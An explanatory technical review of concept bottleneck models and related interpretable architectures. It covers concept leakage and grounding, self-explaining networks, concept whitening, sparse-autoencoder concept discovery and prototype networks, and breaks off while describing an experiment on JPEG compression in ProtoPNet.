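# What makes a concept interpretable in concept bottleneck models, and why learned concepts miss their intended meaning

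## What a concept bottleneck model is, and what "intended meaning" asks of it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates whether certain named properties, the concepts, are present in the input, then predicts a label from those estimates alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might produce numbers for "red wing" and "hooked beak" before it predicts a species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and usual form. Programs for recognising faces and animals already worked this way around 2009, before networks that predict labels directly from pixels became more accurate.

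The attraction is that a person can read the intermediate step. A radiologist can see that a high arthritis grade came with a high number for bone spurs. If she thinks the "spur" is an artefact of the x-ray, she can change the number and see what happens to the grade. This assumes that the number labelled "bone spur" reflects bone spurs, which is harder to establish than it looks.

CBMs belong to a wider family, concept-based models, which all predict through a small set of learned concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, sort the family by supervision. CBMs sit at one end, because they learn from concept labels. At the other end are models that learn concepts from the task alone and leave their users to work out what each one means. (Usage varies. Some papers write "CBM" for the whole family and "CBNM" for the kind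 with concept labels.)

### From input to scores to label

The model's input, $x$, might be the pixels of a photograph. One part of the model, $g$, turns $x$ into $k$ concept scores, $g(x) = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$. The other part, $f$, turns those scores into a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A score is soft if it can take any value in a range, such as a probability of 0.83, and hard if the model rounds it to present or absent. Task accuracy is how often $f(g(x))$ is the right label, and concept accuracy is how often the scores match the concept labels.

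To train such a model one needs inputs that come with both kinds of label. Designers can fit the two parts separately, one after the other, or together, a choice with consequences for what the scores end up containing. Most of the evidence about learned concepts comes from a few data sets:

- CUB: 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, which Koh and colleagues fixed by majority vote within each species.
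- OAI: 36,369 knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with a four-level severity grade and ten clinical features that radiologists assessed.
- MNIST: images of handwritten digits.
- dSprites: 737,280 small black-and-white images of a simple shape, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as hair colour.

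### One bird, three concepts

In the simplest and commonest case $f$ is linear. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, write the score of class $y$ as

$$s_y(x) = \sum_j w_{yj}\, z_j(x),$$

where the weight $w_{yj}$ is the relevance of concept $j$ to class $y$. A function called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total.

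Suppose the photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on its shoulder, and the model has to choose between this species and a crow. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight for blackbird | Product | Weight for crow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black body | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| red shoulder | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | −3 | −2.4 |
| thick beak | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
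| Class score | | | 3.9 | | −0.3 |

Softmax gives the blackbird a probability of about 98.5%. The list of weights and scores explains this prediction. The black body counted equally for both species, the red shoulder made the blackbird score higher, and the beak slightly favoured the crow. A user can also intervene. If she sets "red shoulder" to 0, the class scores become 1.5 for the blackbird and 2.1 for the crow, and the crow's probability rises to about 65%.

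Unlike an explanation produced afterwards by a separate procedure, this one cannot be wrong about how the scores led to the label. Anyone who has the weights and scores can recompute the class score by hand, and nothing else about the photograph affects it. But this kind of explanation depends on $f$ being simple. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds but a small three-layer network for x-rays. That network has no fixed weight for each concept, so one has to change a score and see how the grade changes. In both cases, the user learns how the prediction depends on the model's score for a concept such as swelling or bone spurs, but not what would happen if a doctor treated the patient's swelling.

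The weak point is earlier in the model, where $g$, a deep network as opaque as any other, produces the scores. If "red shoulder" were renamed "concept 2", every number in the table would stay the same, but the explanation would no longer tell the user anything about birds. Its meaning comes entirely from the concept names, and calculating the prediction doesn't test whether those names are accurate. This is why Marconato and colleagues say that these models are "only interpretable insofar as their concepts are".

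In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) says that one reason to call a linear model transparent is that each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, a property he calls decomposability. This requires each input to be interpretable on its own, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. The inputs to a CBM's linear layer are heavily engineered, since they are the outputs of a deep network, so the layer is decomposable only if training has given each score the meaning of its name. Lipton adds that even when the inputs are interpretable, reading the weights one at a time can be misleading. For example, vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy. The weight on "red shoulder" likewise depends on which other concepts are in the list.

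### Accuracy, leakage and grounding

The intended meaning of a concept is the property of the input that the model's users take its name to refer to. For "red shoulder", it is the colour of a patch of feathers, as a birdwatcher would judge it. For "sclerosis", one of the OAI concepts, it is what a radiologist means by the word, which a layperson may not know.

People can mean three things when they say a score has its intended meaning. The score may have high concept accuracy, meaning it predicts the concept label well. It may be free of leakage, meaning it carries only that concept's information. Or it may be grounded, meaning it depends on the visual evidence a person would use. CBM training directly rewards only concept accuracy.

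Concept bottleneck models predict concept labels accurately on the usual data sets. The bird models of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of the labels wrong. This is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because on average only about one label in ten is positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Still, the models clearly learned to predict the labels.

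To see why freedom from leakage does not follow, it helps to have a measure of information. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a score $Z$ and a concept $C$ it is

$$I(Z;C) = \sum_{z,c} p(z,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,c)}{p(z)\,p(c)}.$$

If a concept is present in half of all photographs and a hard score of 0 or 1 always matches it, only two combinations of concept and score occur, each with probability 1/2. If the two were unrelated, each combination would have probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. It falls to about 0.53 bits if the score matches the concept nine times in ten, with the errors spread evenly, and to zero if the score is set by a coin toss.

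Suppose there are four equally common species, two with red shoulders and two without. The true concept carries one bit about the species, because it halves the field. Suppose also that a soft score is 0.95 and 0.85 for the two red-shouldered species, and 0.15 and 0.05 for the others. The rounded score is always right, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the unrounded score identifies the species exactly, which takes two bits. The extra bit is leakage, and $f$ can use it because it receives the unrounded score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition for this kind of leakage as $I(Z;Y) > I(C;Y)$, where $Y$ is the task label. A score can also leak information about another concept, beyond what the two true concepts share.

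Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the gap to the training objective. The objective encourages each component of the model's representation to make its concept recoverable, which amounts to increasing the mutual information $I(Z;C)$, but it has no term that removes other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. In statistical terms, the component is sufficient for the concept but not necessarily minimal.

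Real models do put extra information in their concept scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with just one concept in the bottleneck. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. When they trained the two parts of the model together, the error was 0.44 to 0.50. The error could hardly have been so much lower if the score carried only information about its concept.

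High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee grounding either, because it is an average over a sample, where different properties can occur together. Red-winged blackbirds, for example, often perch among reeds. If every red-shouldered bird in the data sat in reeds and no other bird did, a reed detector would have perfect concept accuracy for "red shoulder". Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can do well on a skewed validation set. They treat concept scores as aligned with the true concepts when accuracy is perfect "across all possible inputs", including blackbirds away from reeds, but no test set comes close to covering all of those inputs. Even perfect accuracy on every possible input would constrain only the rounded score, so the leaking score in the four-species example could still meet that standard.

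Ungrounded scores seem to occur in practice, though each of the early signs is weak on its own. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for bird concepts that the models had predicted correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. However, they suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, masked the relevant parts of a bird in one photograph. The scores of several affected concepts went up, and the model still gave the correct species. But a bird with parts masked is unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone might make the scores erratic.

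Leakage and poor grounding can each occur without the other, so a test for one is little help in detecting the other. The reed detector, rounded to 0 or 1, leaks nothing in that data set because it equals the label on every photograph, but it responds to reeds instead of shoulder feathers. A score could also depend only on the shoulder feathers and still leak, if it varied with the size and exact hue of the patch in a way that revealed the species.

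### No agreed definition, hence heuristics

No one has defined "interpretable" well enough that we could train for it directly and perhaps avoid these troubles. Lipton observed that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature pointed to the latter. Some authors meant that a person could step through the whole calculation, others that each part made sense, and others that the model came with plausible explanations after the fact. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

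In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. This definition is sensible, but it gives no quantity to measure. They found that researchers either showed a system to be useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or picked a measurable proxy such as sparsity (few non-zero parts) and optimised that. They wrote that both approaches rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, since people's judgement is the right first test, but it leaves no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few example cases. They advised using a proxy alone mainly where experiments with people had already validated it.

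Nine years later, Espinosa Zarlenga still finds no measurable definition of interpretability that applies across tasks. Researchers working on concept-based models instead use task accuracy, concept accuracy, and whether predictions improve when a user supplies correct concept values as proxies. He concludes that a claim such as "leakage makes a model uninterpretable" cannot be tested until someone defines what "uninterpretable" means.

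Designers have to train their models on something in the meantime, and what they use are heuristic criteria. A heuristic criterion is a training penalty, a constraint or a source of supervision that is meant to encourage interpretable concepts, without a definition of interpretability that anyone has shown it to meet. Very often it enters as an extra term in the training objective,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R,$$

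where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the label, $R$ is the criterion and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In a CBM, $R$ is the error on the concept labels. Other models put in $R$ a penalty on concepts that are active too often, or constrain concepts to be uncorrelated or to match pieces of training images.

A heuristic criterion may work well for reasons nobody has spelled out. But some of the criteria in use conflict with each other, as Marconato and colleagues complain. For example, a bird with a black wing has a dark wing, so two scores that match the labels "black wing" and "dark wing" must be correlated. A constraint that forbids correlated concepts would make at least one of them wrong.

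## First view: concepts should be sparse, diverse or uncorrelated

Some heuristic criteria concern only the pattern of concept scores: how many are active at once, whether they overlap, and whether they rise and fall together. A designer can impose most of these structural criteria without concept labels, which are expensive to collect. The model may then also find useful concepts that nobody had thought to list.

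Structure should also help the reader. A user can take in a class score with three terms, as in the blackbird example, but not one with 112 terms, one for each CUB attribute. If only a few concepts are active on each photograph, the remaining terms are zero and the explanation stays short.

Overlap causes a subtler problem by making the weights ambiguous. Suppose two scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are always equal because both respond to a red shoulder. The weights 3 and 0 then give the same class score as the weights 5 and −2 on every photograph, so both pairs fit the data equally well. With the second pair, a user who looked only at $z_2$ would conclude that a red shoulder counts against the blackbird. If the concepts do not overlap, she can read each weight separately.

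However, "non-overlapping" and "uncorrelated" are different requirements that can conflict. Two concepts that each appear in a tenth of all photographs, but never in the same one, have a correlation of about −0.11. To be uncorrelated, they would have to appear together in one photograph in a hundred.

### Self-explaining neural networks

An early attempt to build these ideas into a network came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They began with linear regression, which they considered interpretable because its inputs are real measurements, each coefficient shows how far its input pushes the prediction up or down, and the contributions simply add. They then made the model more powerful while trying to keep these properties. In the simplest case, the score of a class is

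$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its relevance weight. The weights in the blackbird table were the same for every photograph. In a self-explaining network, a second deep network computes a fresh set of weights for each input, and most of the model's power lies there. The explanation is again the list of scores and weights, so $k$ has to be small.

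Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would ideally have taken the concepts from experts. For cases where no expert list exists, they proposed three criteria as a reasonable minimum, while conceding that the task of learning interpretable concepts "remains ill-defined":

- Fidelity: the concept scores should preserve the relevant information in the input. To encourage this, they trained $h$ as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses the input and the other tries to rebuild it from the compressed version.
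- Diversity: a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to represent each input. They encouraged this with a sparsity penalty, which pushes most scores towards zero.
- Grounding: people should understand each concept immediately. For this they showed, for each concept, the handful of training examples with the highest scores.

"Grounding" here means that people can tell what a concept is, not that its score depends on the right visual evidence. It is also the only criterion of the three that mentions people, and the only one that has no effect on training. The examples come in afterwards, when the concepts are already fixed, and the user has to work out what they have in common. (Prototype layers, the subject of the next section, bring the examples into training itself.)

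The full training objective is

$$L = L_y + \lambda L_\theta + \xi L_h,$$

where $L_y$ measures errors on the label, $L_h$ is the autoencoder's penalty, and $L_\theta$ is a stability penalty on the relevance weights. The weights need such a penalty because they can change from one input to the next. Suppose the weight on a "diagonal stroke" concept is 2 for some image of a digit. A user will take this to mean that a slightly stronger stroke would raise the class score. But if strengthening the stroke also changed the weight to −2, the class score would fall, and the explanation would have misled her about an almost identical image.

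The penalty is

$$L_\theta = \left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \right\rVert.$$

The first term is how the class score changes when the pixels change slightly. The matrix $J_h(x)$ records how each concept score changes with each pixel, so the second term is how the class score would change if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the two terms differ by $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$, the part of the change that comes from changes in the weights. When this difference is small, the network behaves near $x$ like a linear model with the weights that the user sees.

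The penalty seems to work, since small changes to the input altered the explanations of self-explaining networks much less than those of popular methods that explain a trained network from outside. Accuracy on the MNIST digits fell slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. But the penalty constrains the weights, not the concepts, so a concept with no recognisable meaning can still have a stable weight. The experiments on tabular data used the input columns as the concepts, so they could not test whether the network learns meaningful ones.

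The evidence about learned concepts is mostly example images. For one MNIST concept, the top examples shared a diagonal stroke, common in 7s, and for another they were stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the concepts corresponded to conspicuous colours or patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error. But top examples can make a concept look more consistent than it is, because they show only its strongest responses. Most explanations involve middling scores, where the concept may be responding to something else.

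### Looking for radiologists' concepts

If sparsity and diversity led networks towards the concepts people use, those concepts should be easier to find in a self-explaining network than in an ordinary one. Koh and colleagues tested this on the knee x-rays. They trained a self-explaining network with ten learned concepts to predict the arthritis grade, without giving it the radiologists' labels for the ten clinical features. They then fitted linear probes, which predict each clinical feature from a weighted sum of the network's concept scores. For comparison, they fitted probes to several layers of an ordinary network and kept the best.

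| Model | Average error on clinical features |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, read with a probe | 0.680 |
| Self-explaining network, read with a probe | 0.676 |
| Concept bottleneck models, read directly | 0.527 to 0.543 |

The error is the root mean square error on features that Koh and colleagues had standardised, so always guessing the average would give about 1. Both probes therefore recovered a good deal of clinical information, but the self-explaining network had no real advantage, because the gap of 0.004 is far smaller than the variation between training runs.

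It is unsurprising that the bottleneck models did better, since they were trained with the clinical labels. The self-explaining network may still have learned sensible concepts that radiologists don't use, and the probe found about as much clinical information in its ten scores as in a much wider layer of the ordinary network. The test was also small, with two training runs on one data set. The software needed too much memory to run on the birds. But the probe could combine all ten scores to predict "bone spur", so even an excellent result wouldn't have shown that any single score meant "bone spur".

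The result is consistent with theory. Marconato and colleagues argue that sparsity or orthogonality alone cannot stop a model from capturing features that mean nothing to people. They also argue that a known impossibility proof, explained in a later section, applies to self-explaining networks.

### Concept whitening

The case for uncorrelated concepts starts from a problem with interpreting trained networks. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, such as the direction from the origin towards the activations for pictures of airplanes. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out that if all the activations lie far from the origin, or in a long, thin cloud, the directions for unrelated concepts such as "airplane" and "bed" can be nearly the same. In an ordinary 18-layer image network,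 they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 between the activations for images of different concepts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles.

Their remedy is a module that replaces one of the network's normalisation layers. It begins by whitening the activations $z$, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

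After this step, every axis has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two axes are correlated. But the axes may not correspond to meaningful concepts. Suppose two of them measure redness $r$ and size $s$. The mixtures $(r+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(r-s)/\sqrt{2}$ also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, although neither is a familiar concept. Every other rotation of the axes also meets the criterion.

So the module also has to choose a rotation, and this is where the concepts come in. For each concept $j$ the designer supplies a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example images. Training then looks for the rotation matrix $Q$, with columns $q_j$, that solves

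$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top \psi(z(x)) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I.$$

In words, the examples of concept $j$ should score as high as possible on axis $j$, while all the axes stay at right angles. Training alternates between learning the task and adjusting the rotation, with one adjustment for every 20 batches of task training.

The example sets are supervision, because someone has to decide which pictures show a bed. Chen and colleagues took theirs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. Decorrelation keeps the axes distinct, but any meaning they have comes from these examples. Marconato and colleagues first presented the method as an orthogonality heuristic, which leaves out the example sets. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023)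 later grouped it with the methods that use concept supervision, which seems right.

Adding the module changed accuracy on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, by less than one percentage point after only one extra pass through the data. It also separated the concepts, reducing the average similarity between images of different concepts from 0.74 to 0.05. An ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the same concepts stayed at around 0.74, so learning to recognise the concepts was not enough to separate them.

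These numbers are less impressive as evidence about meaning, because whitening comes close to enforcing low similarity between concepts by construction. Whitening also pushed images of the same concept apart. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them fell only from 0.94 to 0.35, which implies that the average similarity of two images of the same concept fell from about 0.8 to about 0.15. A better sign is that the axes generally ranked new pictures of their concept above other pictures more reliably than directions found in a finished network did. But this is a form of concept accuracy, so it has the limits already described.

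What the axes respond to depends on where the module sits in the network. In the 16th layer, the top images for "airplane" showed airplanes. In the second layer, they mostly showed a white or grey object against a blue background, while the axis for "bed" responded to warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed". Chen and colleagues treat this as a discovery about how networks build complex concepts from simple ones, but it also shows that the axis names can mislead users. An axis can be uncorrelated with the others, fitted to real pictures of airplanes, and still respond to blue backgrounds. Moving the module to a later layer does not entirely solve this problem. A sunset rose in the "airplane" ranking in later layers, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be because the network uses skies to detect airplanes.

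In a medical example, one concept was "age < 20", fitted to images of skin lesions from young patients. A patient's age is not visible in a lesion, so the axis can only respond to features that tend to accompany youth.

Concept whitening also explains less than a bottleneck does, because the experiments fitted only a few named concepts at once and the classifier still received all the layer's unnamed axes. Chen and colleagues say that the module gives some insight into the network but does not fully explain its calculations. They also concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because airplanes and skies do occur together. They suggest grouping related concepts and allowing scores to be correlated within a group but not between groups. This would better match how concepts occur together in the world, but someone would have to choose the groups.

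### Sparse autoencoders and "discover-then-name"

Sparsity has returned in a different form with sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models. A self-explaining network has few concepts in total, whereas a sparse autoencoder often has thousands, with only a few active on any one input. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders use a larger set of units because this might give each feature its own unit.

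Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used this idea to build a concept-based model without concept labels. They started from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The method has three steps:

1. Discover. CLIP turns an image into a vector $a$. The autoencoder computes unit activations $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat a = W_D^\top s$. Training minimises $\lVert \hat a - a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert s\rVert_1$, so it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity.
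2. Name. Each unit has a dictionary vector, which is what it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The method compares this vector with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words, and the closest word becomes the unit's name.
3. Predict. A linear layer with few non-zero weights predicts the task label from the unit activations.

The first step uses fidelity and sparsity, as the self-explaining network does, but applies them to CLIP's vectors instead of pixels. Naming the concepts no longer requires a person to look at examples. The model loses very little accuracy. With one version of CLIP, it classified 72.9% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors.

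Rao and colleagues find that sparsity often produces units that people can interpret, though they acknowledge that it does not guarantee them. In their user study, people looked at the images that activated a unit most and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the unit's name described it. The units did better than CLIP's own neurons on both questions. However, the images became less consistent as the match between unit and word got weaker. Some units had no recognisable meaning, and others had a clear meaning but the wrong name.

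One problem is that the method always returns a name, even if no good one is available. It named two units "bridges", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the vocabulary included these finer terms, the method distinguished the two units. When "bridge" was removed, it named them "prague" and "lisbon", presumably because Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge. In another example, "toaster" appeared among the reasons for classifying a scene as a junkyard. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the corroded surfaces, which is plausible, but a user who read the explanation without seeing the picture would not guess it.

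The paper also includes a small comparison with human labels, using scene photographs with labelled attributes. It measures agreement with the Jaccard index, the overlap between two sets as a percentage of everything in either. The autoencoder's units scored 18.3, and querying CLIP directly for each attribute scored 22.0. Both scores are low, and on this test the autoencoder did slightly worse than CLIP, the model it was meant to clarify.

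An intervention gave more encouraging results. Rao and colleagues trained a model to distinguish land birds from water birds on photographs where land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. When they kept only the bird-related concepts, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds over water, and from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds over land. The units evidently separate birds from backgrounds fairly well. But this division is coarse, so a unit could be correctly sorted as bird or background even if its name is quite inaccurate.

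### Do the units match their names?

Direct tests are still scarce, partly because concepts are normally checked against human labels for an agreed list, whereas discover-then-name produces its list during training. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, left the method out of their comparison with expert labels for this reason. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also notes a lack of realistic images with known concepts for testing such units.

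One alternative is to accept a name only if the match is good. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) required a cosine similarity above 0.42 between unit and word, and at least twice the similarity of the runner-up word. Autoencoders that keep only the few largest activations for each image had 3 to 8 times as many passing units as ReLU autoencoders, which supports the idea that stricter sparsity helps. Few concepts seemed to have units of their own, but the vocabulary made this hard to judge. It contained "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a unit that tracked blue perfectly could fail because the runner-up word matched it almost as well. The test also compares vectors inside CLIP without checking how the unit behaves on images.

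*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides strong evidence that the units are diverse. It compared the 16 top images for each of some 12,000 units, and only 20 of about 75 million pairs had a Jaccard index above one half. This is not evidence that the units are named correctly, since two units could share no images and both be misnamed.

*CFM* (2026) checked concept names against images by using a language model to judge whether the concepts named for a photograph were present in it. It included randomly drawn names as a baseline, because names for common objects could look accurate by chance. Even with that baseline, the presence of a named object doesn't show that the unit responds to it. A unit that responded to water would get credit for the name "boat" in every harbour picture that contained one.

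A language model may also choose the wrong names. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model that named concepts from highlighted images of moles seems to have over-interpreted faint artefacts of the highlighting. In the same paper, discover-then-name predicted poorly when explanations were limited to about five concepts, possibly because so few general-purpose concepts cannot distinguish a class. This weakens the original case for sparsity, since a few active units out of thousands make a short explanation only if those few are enough for the task.

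There may also be no single best pairing of units and names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points and compares it with the set that activates a unit. It shows that finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit can give different pairings. For example, "bridges" may be the best single word for each of the two "bridges" units, yet neither responds to all bridges, so a low score on one is poor evidence that a photograph contains no bridge.

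A more demanding approach is to look for counterexamples. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that a single comparison with CLIP's word vectors tends to miss them, and recommends editing or generating images to test, for instance, whether a unit responds to colour or shape. This is impractical for thousands of units but feasible for the few dozen a particular task needs, and a person can then check the proposed names. That person also has to ask why the classifier uses each unit, because a correctly named concept may help only through a spurious correlation with the label.

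## Second view: concepts should match example images

A model can also make a concept recognisable by showing an example of it. Birdwatchers explain an identification by pointing to a picture in a field guide, and radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical tumours. If every concept came with a real photograph, or part of one, a model could explain its predictions in the same way, for instance by showing that a bird's shoulder resembles the shoulder in a photograph. It would need neither concept labels nor a vocabulary, so it could not give a concept the wrong name, as discover-then-name sometimes does. A user who doesn't know the word "supercilium" can still see a pale stripe above a bird's eye.

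A self-explaining network uses example images only after training, whereas a prototype network uses them to calculate its concept scores. Each concept in a prototype network is a stored example, called a prototype, and its score is the similarity between the input and that prototype.

### From whole images to image parts

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that compared whole images. An autoencoder turns each image into a short vector, and the network predicts the label from the distances between this vector and a few prototype vectors. One penalty pulls every prototype towards some training image, and another pulls every training image towards some prototype. The autoencoder's decoder turns each prototype into a picture. With 15 prototypes, the network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly,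 practically the same accuracy as two similar networks without a prototype layer.

Digits are easy to draw, however. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, report that the decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Whole images are also a coarse unit of comparison for birds, where two species may differ only in a wing bar. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, compares parts of images and has no decoder. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

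1. Patch features. An ordinary image network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image.
2. Distance. Each prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. The network computes its squared distance to all 49 patch vectors.
3. Similarity. The closest patch determines the concept score,
$$g_j(x) = \max_{z \in \text{patches}(x)} \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$
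where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
4. Class score. A linear layer adds up the concept scores with a weight for each, as in the blackbird table.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.02 scores 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 scores 1.5. The last two scores are close to those in one of the paper's examples, where a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

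The user sees the photograph with a box around the best-matching region, the training image patch that represents the prototype, and the score. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the model matched the bird's head to a prototypical head with a score of 6.499 and its wing to a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. The model has ten prototypes for each of the 200 CUB species, or 2,000 in total.

### How training shapes the prototypes

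ProtoPNet learns from species labels alone. In the first stage of training, it minimises the classification error plus two weighted terms:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j:\, p_j \in P_{y_i}} \; \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j:\, p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \; \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j\rVert^2.$$

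Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes that belong to the species in image $i$. The clustering term, Clst, is small when every training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, is small when every patch is far from the prototypes of other species. During this stage the linear layer's weights are fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species.

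The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype $p_j$ with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same species, so that each prototype corresponds exactly to one patch in one photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that this step cannot change a prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the prediction was confident enough. The guarantee is rather loose, since with ten prototypes per species it requires a gap of about 14 between the two highest class scores. The last stage adjusts the linear layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero, so that explanations rely less on what the bird does not look like.

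Using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. ProtoPNet classified 76% to 80% of cropped bird photographs correctly, depending on the underlying image network. This was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than the same network without prototypes, and slightly higher for two of the six networks.

Projection ensures that the picture shown for a prototype is a real one, but the patches that score highly on the prototype may not look like that picture. The network measures distance between its own feature vectors, and the training objective contains no information about what people find similar. Chen and colleagues report that the closest patches to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as albatross heads or the yellow wing stripes of a warbler, but closest patches have the same drawback as top example images in self-explaining networks.

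The separation term may even work against familiar concepts. Training penalises a blackbird's "black body" prototype because it would also match every crow, although "black body" is a good concept. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, where a prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the field sparrow's, even though the two look almost identical to a person.

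### Similar to the network, similar to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state the requirement in a testable form. For the explanations to make sense, ProtoPNet should score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. The researchers tested each direction on the CUB bird dataset.

In their first experiment, they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but a person would not. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, such as a head that the network had matched to the bird's head. They then added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, so that the similarity fell at the head and rose somewhere else, such as the stomach. The species prediction stayed correct, but the explanation now matched the bird's stomach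 to a prototype of a head.

The researchers tried the attack on the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a success if at least one could be moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one image network and 93.0% with another. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

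Someone has to design this noise, and nearly all neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising". Their second experiment is more worrying because it tests a problem that could arise by accident. They applied strong JPEG compression to the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species' images unchanged, as might happen if a data set came from two sources. They then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph, which look almost the same to a person.

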